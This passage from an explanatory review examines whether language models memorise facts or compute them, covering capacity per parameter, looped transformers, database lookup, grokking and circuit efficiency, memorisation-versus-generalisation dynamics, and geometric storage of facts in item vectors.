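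Wang, Tan and colleagues found that each extra bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. This linear relationship accounted for 85% of the variation in the best model size. They fitted it to artificial networks of facts, but it also came close to the best model size for a real network with 14,505 items and 310,116 facts. This is encouraging, though it is only one case.

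In the example with 1,000 items, the line predicts that reasoning would need about 744,000 extra parameters compared with a network of zero entropy. That is about 19 times the space needed to store the 8,000 links, which would take about 80,000 bits, or 40,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Comparing the line directly with that storage capacity suggests a factor of 250, but the two figures measure different things.

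Part of the remaining gap may come from the training. The researchers chose the best size after 10,000 steps and found that a smaller model could often reach the best result with longer training, up to a point. The models also had to discover the rules from examples, which isn't necessary for storing facts. The line is therefore useful for comparing networks within this set-up, but not for estimating how much space a commercial model uses to reason.

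### Using the same layers more than once

A looped model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, which adds computation but no parameters. The model can therefore use one copy of a fact at every step in a chain.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same kind of data that Wang, Yue and colleagues had used for their small transformer. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to combine the facts that had been missing from two-hop questions in training, as in the earlier experiment. A four-layer model that ran its layers twice did learn to, although it had the same number of steps and half as many layers to store facts in.

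A loop doesn't guarantee that the second step will work. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a looped model used its second run to combine facts but still did worse with facts it hadn't combined in training. The intermediate item was available after the first run, but not in the form the model normally receives as input. Making the item's vector more like an input vector closed the gap without further training. This fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a model may represent a name differently when producing it than when looking up facts about it.

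Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested how looping, or running a model's layers more than once, affects storage and reasoning. To measure storage, they repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment with models of 1 to 40 million parameters. Models that ran their layers four times stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that ran them once, so looping doesn't increase how many facts a model can store.

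To measure reasoning, they trained models to evaluate arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. All calculations used remainders after division by 23, so there were few facts to learn but many ways to combine them. Accuracy on the longest expressions in each version of the task was:

| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 operations | Up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
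| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

All the looped models run 12 layers in total, so they do about as much computation as the 12-layer model. The two-layer model stores a sixth as many layers, yet it did better on all three versions. Looping also helped models learn Yao and colleagues' three-fact chains from fewer training questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a looped model has less to learn because it doesn't have to learn the same procedure separately in different layers.

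They also trained two larger looped models, called Ouro, on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and on most tests they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion respectively. Other developers had trained the ordinary models on different data, so looping may not explain all of Ouro's advantage. Adding loops helped more in subjects that depend on reasoning than in those that depend on knowledge, which agrees with the smaller experiments. A test of obscure facts, like Bojie Li's, would be a useful check, because the Ouro models should recall roughly as many facts as ordinary models of their own size.

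Looping helps only up to a limit. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro to run its layers four times, and its scores on most tests fell somewhat when the layers ran more than four times. Kohli and colleagues found that extra loops let a model follow longer chains than those in its training data, but too many loops made its answers worse.

In theory, a looped model may need far fewer loops than there are facts in a chain. Zhu and colleagues proved that such a model can repeatedly join paths to find whether two items are connected. One loop can join pairs of links into paths of two, the next can join those into paths of four, and so on. A path of 16 links therefore takes about four loops. However, the proof requires vectors with twice as many entries as there are items, and a type of attention that their language models don't use, so it doesn't show how Ouro reasons.

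### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A model that can search a database doesn't need to store the facts in its parameters. Houliston and colleagues compared the space a model needs with and without database search.

For a model without one, they derived a lower limit by counting. If a model has P parameters of b bits each, it has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. To be able to learn any set of facts, it needs at least one setting for every possible set. With N people, and V₁, V₂ and so on as the number of options for each attribute, this gives

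P ≥ (N/b) × (log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + …).

In the experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Storing these takes about 31.2 bits per person. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs at least 15.6 parameters per person, so its number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of people.

A model with a search tool only has to work out which attribute a question is about, copy the person's name into a search, and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can do this. The number of parameters it needs grows no faster than the square of the number of attributes, and doesn't depend on how many people are in the database.

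They then trained two-layer models with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. To recall 95% of the facts without a tool, the models needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. Each fact contains about 7.8 bits on average, so the models stored roughly 1 bit per parameter, which is within the range that Allen-Zhu and Li found. With a tool, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

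Below that point, the models with a tool tended to memorise the facts anyway. On a new database, they did worse than a model that gave the same answer to every question. They learned to write searches that also worked for new databases only when their training included enough different facts.

The researchers also taught new facts to already trained Llama and SmolLM models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at choosing sensible endings for everyday passages. Learning to search for the facts hardly affected this ability and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts. The damage from memorising doesn't prove that the models were full, since a model with spare capacity can also forget.

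For very large collections of facts, a tool may be the only practical choice. Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters, not counting its token vectors, to memorise the 15 billion facts in Wikidata after seeing each one 100 times. The estimate is very rough because it extends a line fitted to much smaller models.

Using a tool moves the stored facts from the model to a database, and each search takes extra time. It also doesn't remove the need to calculate. If a database lists only when *Polymer* began, a model that looks up the date still has to add the volume number.

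## Why training settles on a calculation or a table

Calculating answers can take much less space than storing them, but this doesn't show that models learn to calculate because their space is limited. Goodfire gives that explanation for the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which also handle months, days and hours. A model has a finite number of parameters, and Goodfire argues that "this optimization pressure incentivizes the reuse of parameters across distinct, but related tasks". Feucht and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

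Morris and colleagues suggest something similar about learning from text in general. Once a model can no longer memorise each example separately, it "is forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". They offer this only as "one theory".

A lack of room can't fully explain the result for months. Feucht and colleagues asked about 12 months and 24 offsets, which makes 288 answers of about 3.6 bits each. A table of them would hold about 1,000 bits and need some 500 of Llama's 8 billion parameters. If space matters here, it must be because a great many small tables have to share the same parameters, or because a table takes up more space than a rule even when it fits.

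Researchers have tested the claim many times by giving small networks plenty of room for a table and seeing whether they learn a rule anyway.

### Addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 80 + 50 is 130, so the answer is 17. A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 87,000 bits.

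Researchers train a small transformer on part of this table and test it on the rest. The network soon gets all of its training sums right but does badly on the others, so it has evidently memorised the training sums. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises to 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues reported this late change in 2022 and named it grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found in 2023 that such a network adds by rotation, much like the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. On a dial with 113 positions, each step is about 3.19°, so 80 sits at 254.9° and 50 at 159.3°. These angles add up to 414.2°, which is 54.2° past a full turn. That is 17 steps, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

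Neighbouring answers on this dial are so close that a small error could confuse them, but the network uses several dials that turn at different speeds. If adding one moves a dial 40 positions instead of one, the answers 17 and 18 are about 127° apart. Answers that are close together on one dial are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the rotation circuit develops gradually, long after the network gets all of its training sums right. This slow growth is not visible in test accuracy, which rises suddenly.

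Grokking is a problem for the simplest version of the capacity claim. A network that has memorised its training sums has room for them and already answers every one correctly, yet it still goes on to learn a rule.

### Why a rule can replace a table that fits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training settles on the rule because it needs smaller parameter values than the table does. Their explanation does not depend on the number of parameters or the bits stored in them.

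Many training methods include weight decay, which penalises large parameter values. The network then minimises

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) Σ θᵢ²,

where the θᵢ are the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction error depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer, so it can keep falling after every answer is correct. To become more confident, a network usually needs larger parameters, which weight decay makes expensive. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it can give the right answer a high score with small parameters.

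A table adds more to the sum of squared parameters with each new training example it has to store, while a rule adds a fixed amount because it already gives the right answer to new examples. Suppose that, at a given level of confidence, a rule adds 300 and a table adds 0.25 per example. With 1,000 examples, the table adds 250, which is less than the rule, but with 4,000 it adds 1,000, which is much more. The two add the same amount at 1,200 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. Since α multiplies both amounts equally, changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't move this point.

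This explains why the network replaces its table, but the long delay also requires the rule to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation where they could set the efficiency and learning speed of each circuit. The simulation produced grokking when the rule was more efficient but slower to learn. When the rule was less efficient, it never took over, and when both circuits learned at the same speed, the network generalised without a delay.

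The network can switch gradually from the table to the rule because the scores from the two circuits add together. As the rule gets stronger, the table can get weaker without making the answers worse. Johnston and colleagues' trapped models had no spare room to build a second method alongside the first.

### Making a network forget the rule

Varma and colleagues tested their explanation on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They first compared how large the parameters had to be for memorising and for using the rule. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that used only the rule, and checked that more than 95% of the strength of the output came from the rotation circuit. At the same level of confidence, memorising took larger parameters as the dataset grew, while the parameter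 size needed for the rule stayed flat. Parameter size also varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values, so the critical dataset size is not the same for every network.

The theory also predicts that a network will abandon a rule it has learned if the dataset becomes small enough. The researchers trained networks on the full table until they had learned the rule, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly affected this threshold, as predicted. The researchers call this drop in accuracy ungrokking, and they found it on other tasks too.

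This is the paper's most persuasive result, because the networks kept the same number of parameters and already had a rule that worked for every remaining example. A shortage of space therefore can't explain why they went back to a table, but a difference in efficiency between the rule and the table can.

If the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up using both. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. Only a few runs, at least six, settled at middling accuracy on unseen sums, including one at 83%. The theory allowed for this result but didn't require it.

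The low critical size matters for the capacity claim. Even 1,500 examples contain only about 10,000 bits, and networks that grok have memorised larger training sets before switching to the rule. The rule therefore becomes more efficient than memorisation well before the network runs out of capacity.

Weight decay can't be the only cause, since grokking also occurs without it, although more slowly and less reliably. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favors efficient circuits, but they did not test this. They also point out that a language model has many circuits, which vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. There may be no single point at which it switches from a table to a rule. A model that dates journals, for instance, could gradually replace some stored years with calculated ones while keeping others.

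### Generalising when the model is full

The best evidence for the capacity claim comes from models that Morris and colleagues trained on web text. A model's predictions on new text got worse as the amount of information in its training text approached its capacity, then improved quickly once the text exceeded that capacity. This turning point depended on the ratio of data to capacity rather than the amount of text alone, so a larger model needed more text to reach it.

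However, Morris and colleagues found the same turning point with random strings. A model can't do better than guess on new random strings, so any improvement there must come from the model becoming less confident in wrong answers, not from learning a rule. Some of the improvement on text may have the same cause. A model could also learn general patterns while it still has room, then make worse predictions on new text by relying too much on memorised details.

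*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tests the capacity claim more directly, with small transformers that learn division modulo a prime number. Models with considerably more room than they needed to memorise the training set still learned the rule without memorising it first. Only larger models grokked, meaning that they memorised the training set before they generalised. If a shortage of room were what made a model generalise at once, grokking should have begun as soon as the model was large enough to hold the training set.

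The paper explains this by comparing how quickly a model memorises answers with how quickly it learns to solve unseen problems. To measure memorising time, the researchers trained each model on random answers with the same information content as the real training set. They then measured how long the same model took to answer unseen division problems correctly. Larger models were faster at both, but memorising speed improved more steeply with size. Grokking should therefore begin at about the size where memorising becomes faster than learning to solve unseen problems.

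Across ten prime numbers, the predicted and observed sizes had almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking began in models about 32% smaller than predicted, so the predicted sizes needed adjustment. The measured time to generalise may also include some memorising, since both can happen in the same training run.

Capacity still matters in this account, because it affects how quickly a model memorises. If f is the fraction of a model's capacity that the training set would fill, the number of epochs (passes through the training set) it takes to memorise random answers is roughly

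12.07 × e^(11.1f).

By this formula, a model takes about 37 epochs to memorise a dataset that would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 epochs, about 85 times as long, to memorise one that would fill half. The slower memorisation gives a rule much more time to develop, even though the table would fit.

Extending the fitted curves to larger primes also suggested that above about 168, memorising would never be reliably faster, whatever the model's size. At 193, 197 and 199, no model size grokked in all ten runs, as predicted. But there were five cases at 173, 181 and 191 that did, so the predicted trend was right but the limit was too low.

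Some results are closer to what the capacity claim predicts. For several primes, the smallest models that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorise the training set, so they must have learned something more compact than a complete table. But their rule still took up nearly as much space as the table would have. A network may need tens of thousands of parameters to carry out a rule that a person can write in one line.

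### Why text and arithmetic give different results

In both studies, a model is more likely to generalise as its training data take up more of its capacity. With text, the change seems to come when the data fill that capacity, but with modular division it comes before that point.

The difference may depend on whether a rule can fully explain the data. The rule for modular division gives the right answer to every training example, so once a model has learned it, memorising examples barely reduces its training error. No rule predicts ordinary text perfectly, so even a model that has learned a lot about English can reduce its training error by memorising the next word of a particular passage. Training therefore continues to favour memorising until the model runs out of capacity.

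Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) provide some support for this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences in which each item was one of ten states, and the probability of each state depended only on the one before it. A fixed set of such probabilities is called a Markov chain, and each training sequence came from one of K chains.

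A model trained on sequences from Markov chains can predict the next state by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works even for new chains. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. Storing those probabilities takes up space in the parameters, but it gives better predictions from short sequences because the model doesn't have to estimate the probabilities from a few examples.

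Depending on the number of chains, the models behaved in three ways:

| Number of training chains | Method learned first, after a brief early stage | Method after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Recalling known chains | Recalling known chains |
| Intermediate | Counting | Recalling known chains |
| Large | Counting | Counting |

The boundary between small and intermediate numbers of chains depends on whether recall or counting develops first. Recall develops more slowly when there are more chains to learn, so models with an intermediate number learn to count first. They still have enough capacity to recall the chains, and they eventually switch to recall because it predicts the training sequences better.

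Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper boundary to a limit on what the model can represent. The model keeps counting for longer as the number of chains approaches this boundary, and halving the remaining distance makes the counting period about four times as long. Beyond the boundary, the model seems unable to recall any chain reliably, rather than storing as many as will fit and counting for the rest. The evidence suggests a bottleneck in the circuit that identifies a chain and retrieves its probabilities, so the model might reach this limit before it has used up its parameters.

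The capacity claim may therefore be right about what a model does after very long training, while the race explains what it does first. Training often stops before the model switches.

### How one method stops another from developing

An earlier experiment shows how whichever method a model learns first can prevent the other from developing at all. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a small transformer a list of 100 random items, each with one of two labels, and asked it for the label of an item on the list. The model could either copy the label from the list or memorise the label of every item in the training data.

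The models memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 different items and learned to copy when there were far more. Near that number, some runs memorised and others copied, but few did both. The labels of 10,000 items contain only 10,000 bits, and the model's MLP had hundreds of thousands of parameters, so it is very unlikely to have run out of capacity.

Nguyen and Reddy explain the change with a simplified model in which the MLP memorises while attention copies. The two contributions add together. At first, copying develops at a rate proportional to

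c₁/N,

where N is the number of items on the list and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. Before the MLP has learned anything, c₁ is 0.5. Once the MLP gives the right label a probability of 99%, c₁ is 0.01, and copying develops 50 times more slowly. If the MLP finishes memorising first, there is no error left to drive the development of copying.

More variety in the data slows memorising because the MLP has more labels to learn. This gives copying time to develop. Once copying works, it removes most of the remaining error, which slows memorising further. Nguyen and Reddy note that capacity could instead be the limit in some architectures, and their analysis offers a way to tell when this is the case.

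They also found that models could lose the ability to copy if training went on for long enough and weight decay penalised large parameters in the attention layer more heavily than those in the MLP. Weight decay therefore favours whichever method incurs the smaller penalty under the particular settings, which isn't always the more general method.

These models copied labels instead of calculating them, so the results may not carry over to arithmetic. But the results show that the number of different examples can affect whether a model switches from stored answers to a more general method, even when it still has space to store more.

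### Structure that saves no space

The experiments so far compare a table with a rule, but a model can also store facts in a way that makes some calculations easy. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on networks of linked items. Each network had many separate paths of equal length leading out from one central item. The models had to learn every link. They also had the harder task of naming the first item on a path when given the last.

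After training on the answers for 75% of the paths, models could answer for the rest with up to 100% accuracy, in networks of as many as 50,000 items. Answering from a table of links should have been very hard to learn, because it means stepping back along the whole path, up to ten steps, and training gave feedback only on the final answer.

The models could do so because they had given similar vectors to items on the same path. Suppose one path contains A1, A2 and A3, all with vectors near (1, 0), and another contains B1, B2 and B3, with vectors near (0, 1). To find the start of the path that ends in A3, a model only has to compare A3 with A1 and B1. Multiplying the vectors gives about 1 for A1 and 0 for B1, so the model finds the answer in one step, even if no training example linked A3 to A1.

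In an ordinary associative memory, where a separate matrix W stores the links, the score for a link between u and v is

score(u, v) = uᵀWv.

In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call a geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors stores the links, and the score can be as simple as

score(u, v) = u·v.

A model that finds an answer this way computes it, but much of the work happens during training, which arranges the vectors.

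This arrangement appeared even when the researchers trained models only on single links, so the models didn't need practice on the harder question to develop it. A lack of space couldn't explain it either, because with vectors of about 400 numbers, a suitable MLP layer can store roughly 400² = 160,000 links, and the largest network had about 100,000, counting both directions.

They also showed that small networks could learn a table if necessary. With the items' vectors fixed at random values, the same set-up stored the links in its other weights. When the vectors were free to change and wide enough, the table formed after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. Training still settled on the arrangement, so speed of learning alone is an incomplete explanation too, unless something favours the slower method later, as in grokking.

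The arrangement didn't save much space either, because these networks have about as many links as items and so contain little repetition to compress. The researchers calculated that a table would need between one and two times as many bits as the geometric memory, and that the size of its parameter values would fall in the same range. A twofold difference could be enough for weight decay to favour the geometric memory, but the arrangement also appeared without weight decay.

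Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever two items are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of A² count the two-step routes between each pair of items, and those of A³ count the three-step routes. As the power rises, a few directions, the leading eigenvectors of A, increasingly dominate the result. If training pushes the items' vectors towards those directions, the vectors will contain information about long routes even though the model was trained only on single links. In a simplified two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that ordinary training did push the vectors this way, even when each vector had more numbers than there were items. They don't know why deeper models settle on the geometric arrangement rather than a table.

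### Moving facts into the vectors

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of storage with invented subjects. Each subject had several relations, such as birthplace and occupation, and the answer to each was random. They proved that a model can store all of a subject's answers in that subject's vector and use a small MLP to pick out the one for the relation being queried. With N subjects and R relations, the length of the vector only has to grow in proportion to R log N.

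The total number of parameters is still about the same as for a table, because each subject has its own vector. The facts have moved from the MLP into these vectors. For example, 4,096 subjects with 16 relations have 65,536 facts of 12 bits each, or about 786,000 bits. If each subject's vector has 128 numbers, the vectors contain about 524,000 parameters, which could hold the facts at 1.5 bits per parameter.

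The trained models used this method. Ravfogel and colleagues recovered the answers from the subjects' vectors with a linear formula. They then froze the rest of the model and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a different set of random facts. The model got many of the new answers right without retraining, so its MLP had learned to select facts instead of storing them.

They also trained models whose subject vectors were fixed at random values, so the facts had to be stored in the other weights. With 16 relations, these models needed vectors of at least 512 numbers to learn every fact, compared with 128 for models whose vectors could change. But the models whose vectors could change stored facts in them even at the larger sizes, where the other weights had enough room for a table. This supports Noroozizadeh and colleagues' view that a model can organise its facts this way even when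 it isn't short of space.

A shortage of space did affect the kind of mistakes the models made. In models too small to learn all the facts, between 78% and 84% of errors were the right answer to a different question about the same subject, such as giving a person's occupation instead of their birthplace. The rate expected by chance was 0.37%. The facts about a subject had begun to overlap in its vector, and the MLP could no longer separate them.

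Ravfogel and colleagues also used a linear formula to recover many facts from a subject's vector in five real language models, most successfully in the middle and later layers. These results are only correlations, so they don't show that the models retrieve facts with the same kind of selector.

### What could make a large model calculate

Nobody has run comparable experiments on how a large language model learns to date journal volumes, but the results from small models suggest that variety in the data and speed of learning may matter more than limited capacity. Suppose a journal has 50 volumes and the training text cites each one ten times. A model that stores the years separately gets ten chances to learn each year, but a model that calculates them gets 500 chances to learn the founding date. It can also practise addition on every other sum in the text. Since Allen-Zhu and Li's models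 needed hundreds of exposures to store facts at their full capacity, the founding date should be much easier to learn than most of the separate years, even in a model with capacity to spare.

The same reasoning could explain why Llama uses its addition neurons to calculate with months. Plain sums are common, so the model may have learned to add early in training. It would then only have had to learn to turn "August" into 8 and 14 into "February". Learning these conversions might have been quicker than learning a separate method, regardless of how many parameters were free.

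Weight decay could add to this advantage by penalizing the storage of one founding date less than the storage of 50 separate years. It could also remove stored years that the calculation has made redundant. But if the model has already learned the year of a much-cited volume, there may be little error left for the calculation to correct, and the stored year could survive.

To separate these causes, researchers could use a single size of model with far more room than it needs. Comparing large and small models wouldn't work, because a larger model both has more room and memorises faster. The researchers could invent journals and vary how often each volume appears, while keeping the number of volumes the same. They could then check whether changing the founding date inside the model shifts its answers. If only a shortage of room leads to calculation, the model should store the years in every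 case. If speed matters, the model should calculate when each volume appears a few times and store more of the years when each appears thousands of times. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would show how much the result depends on it.
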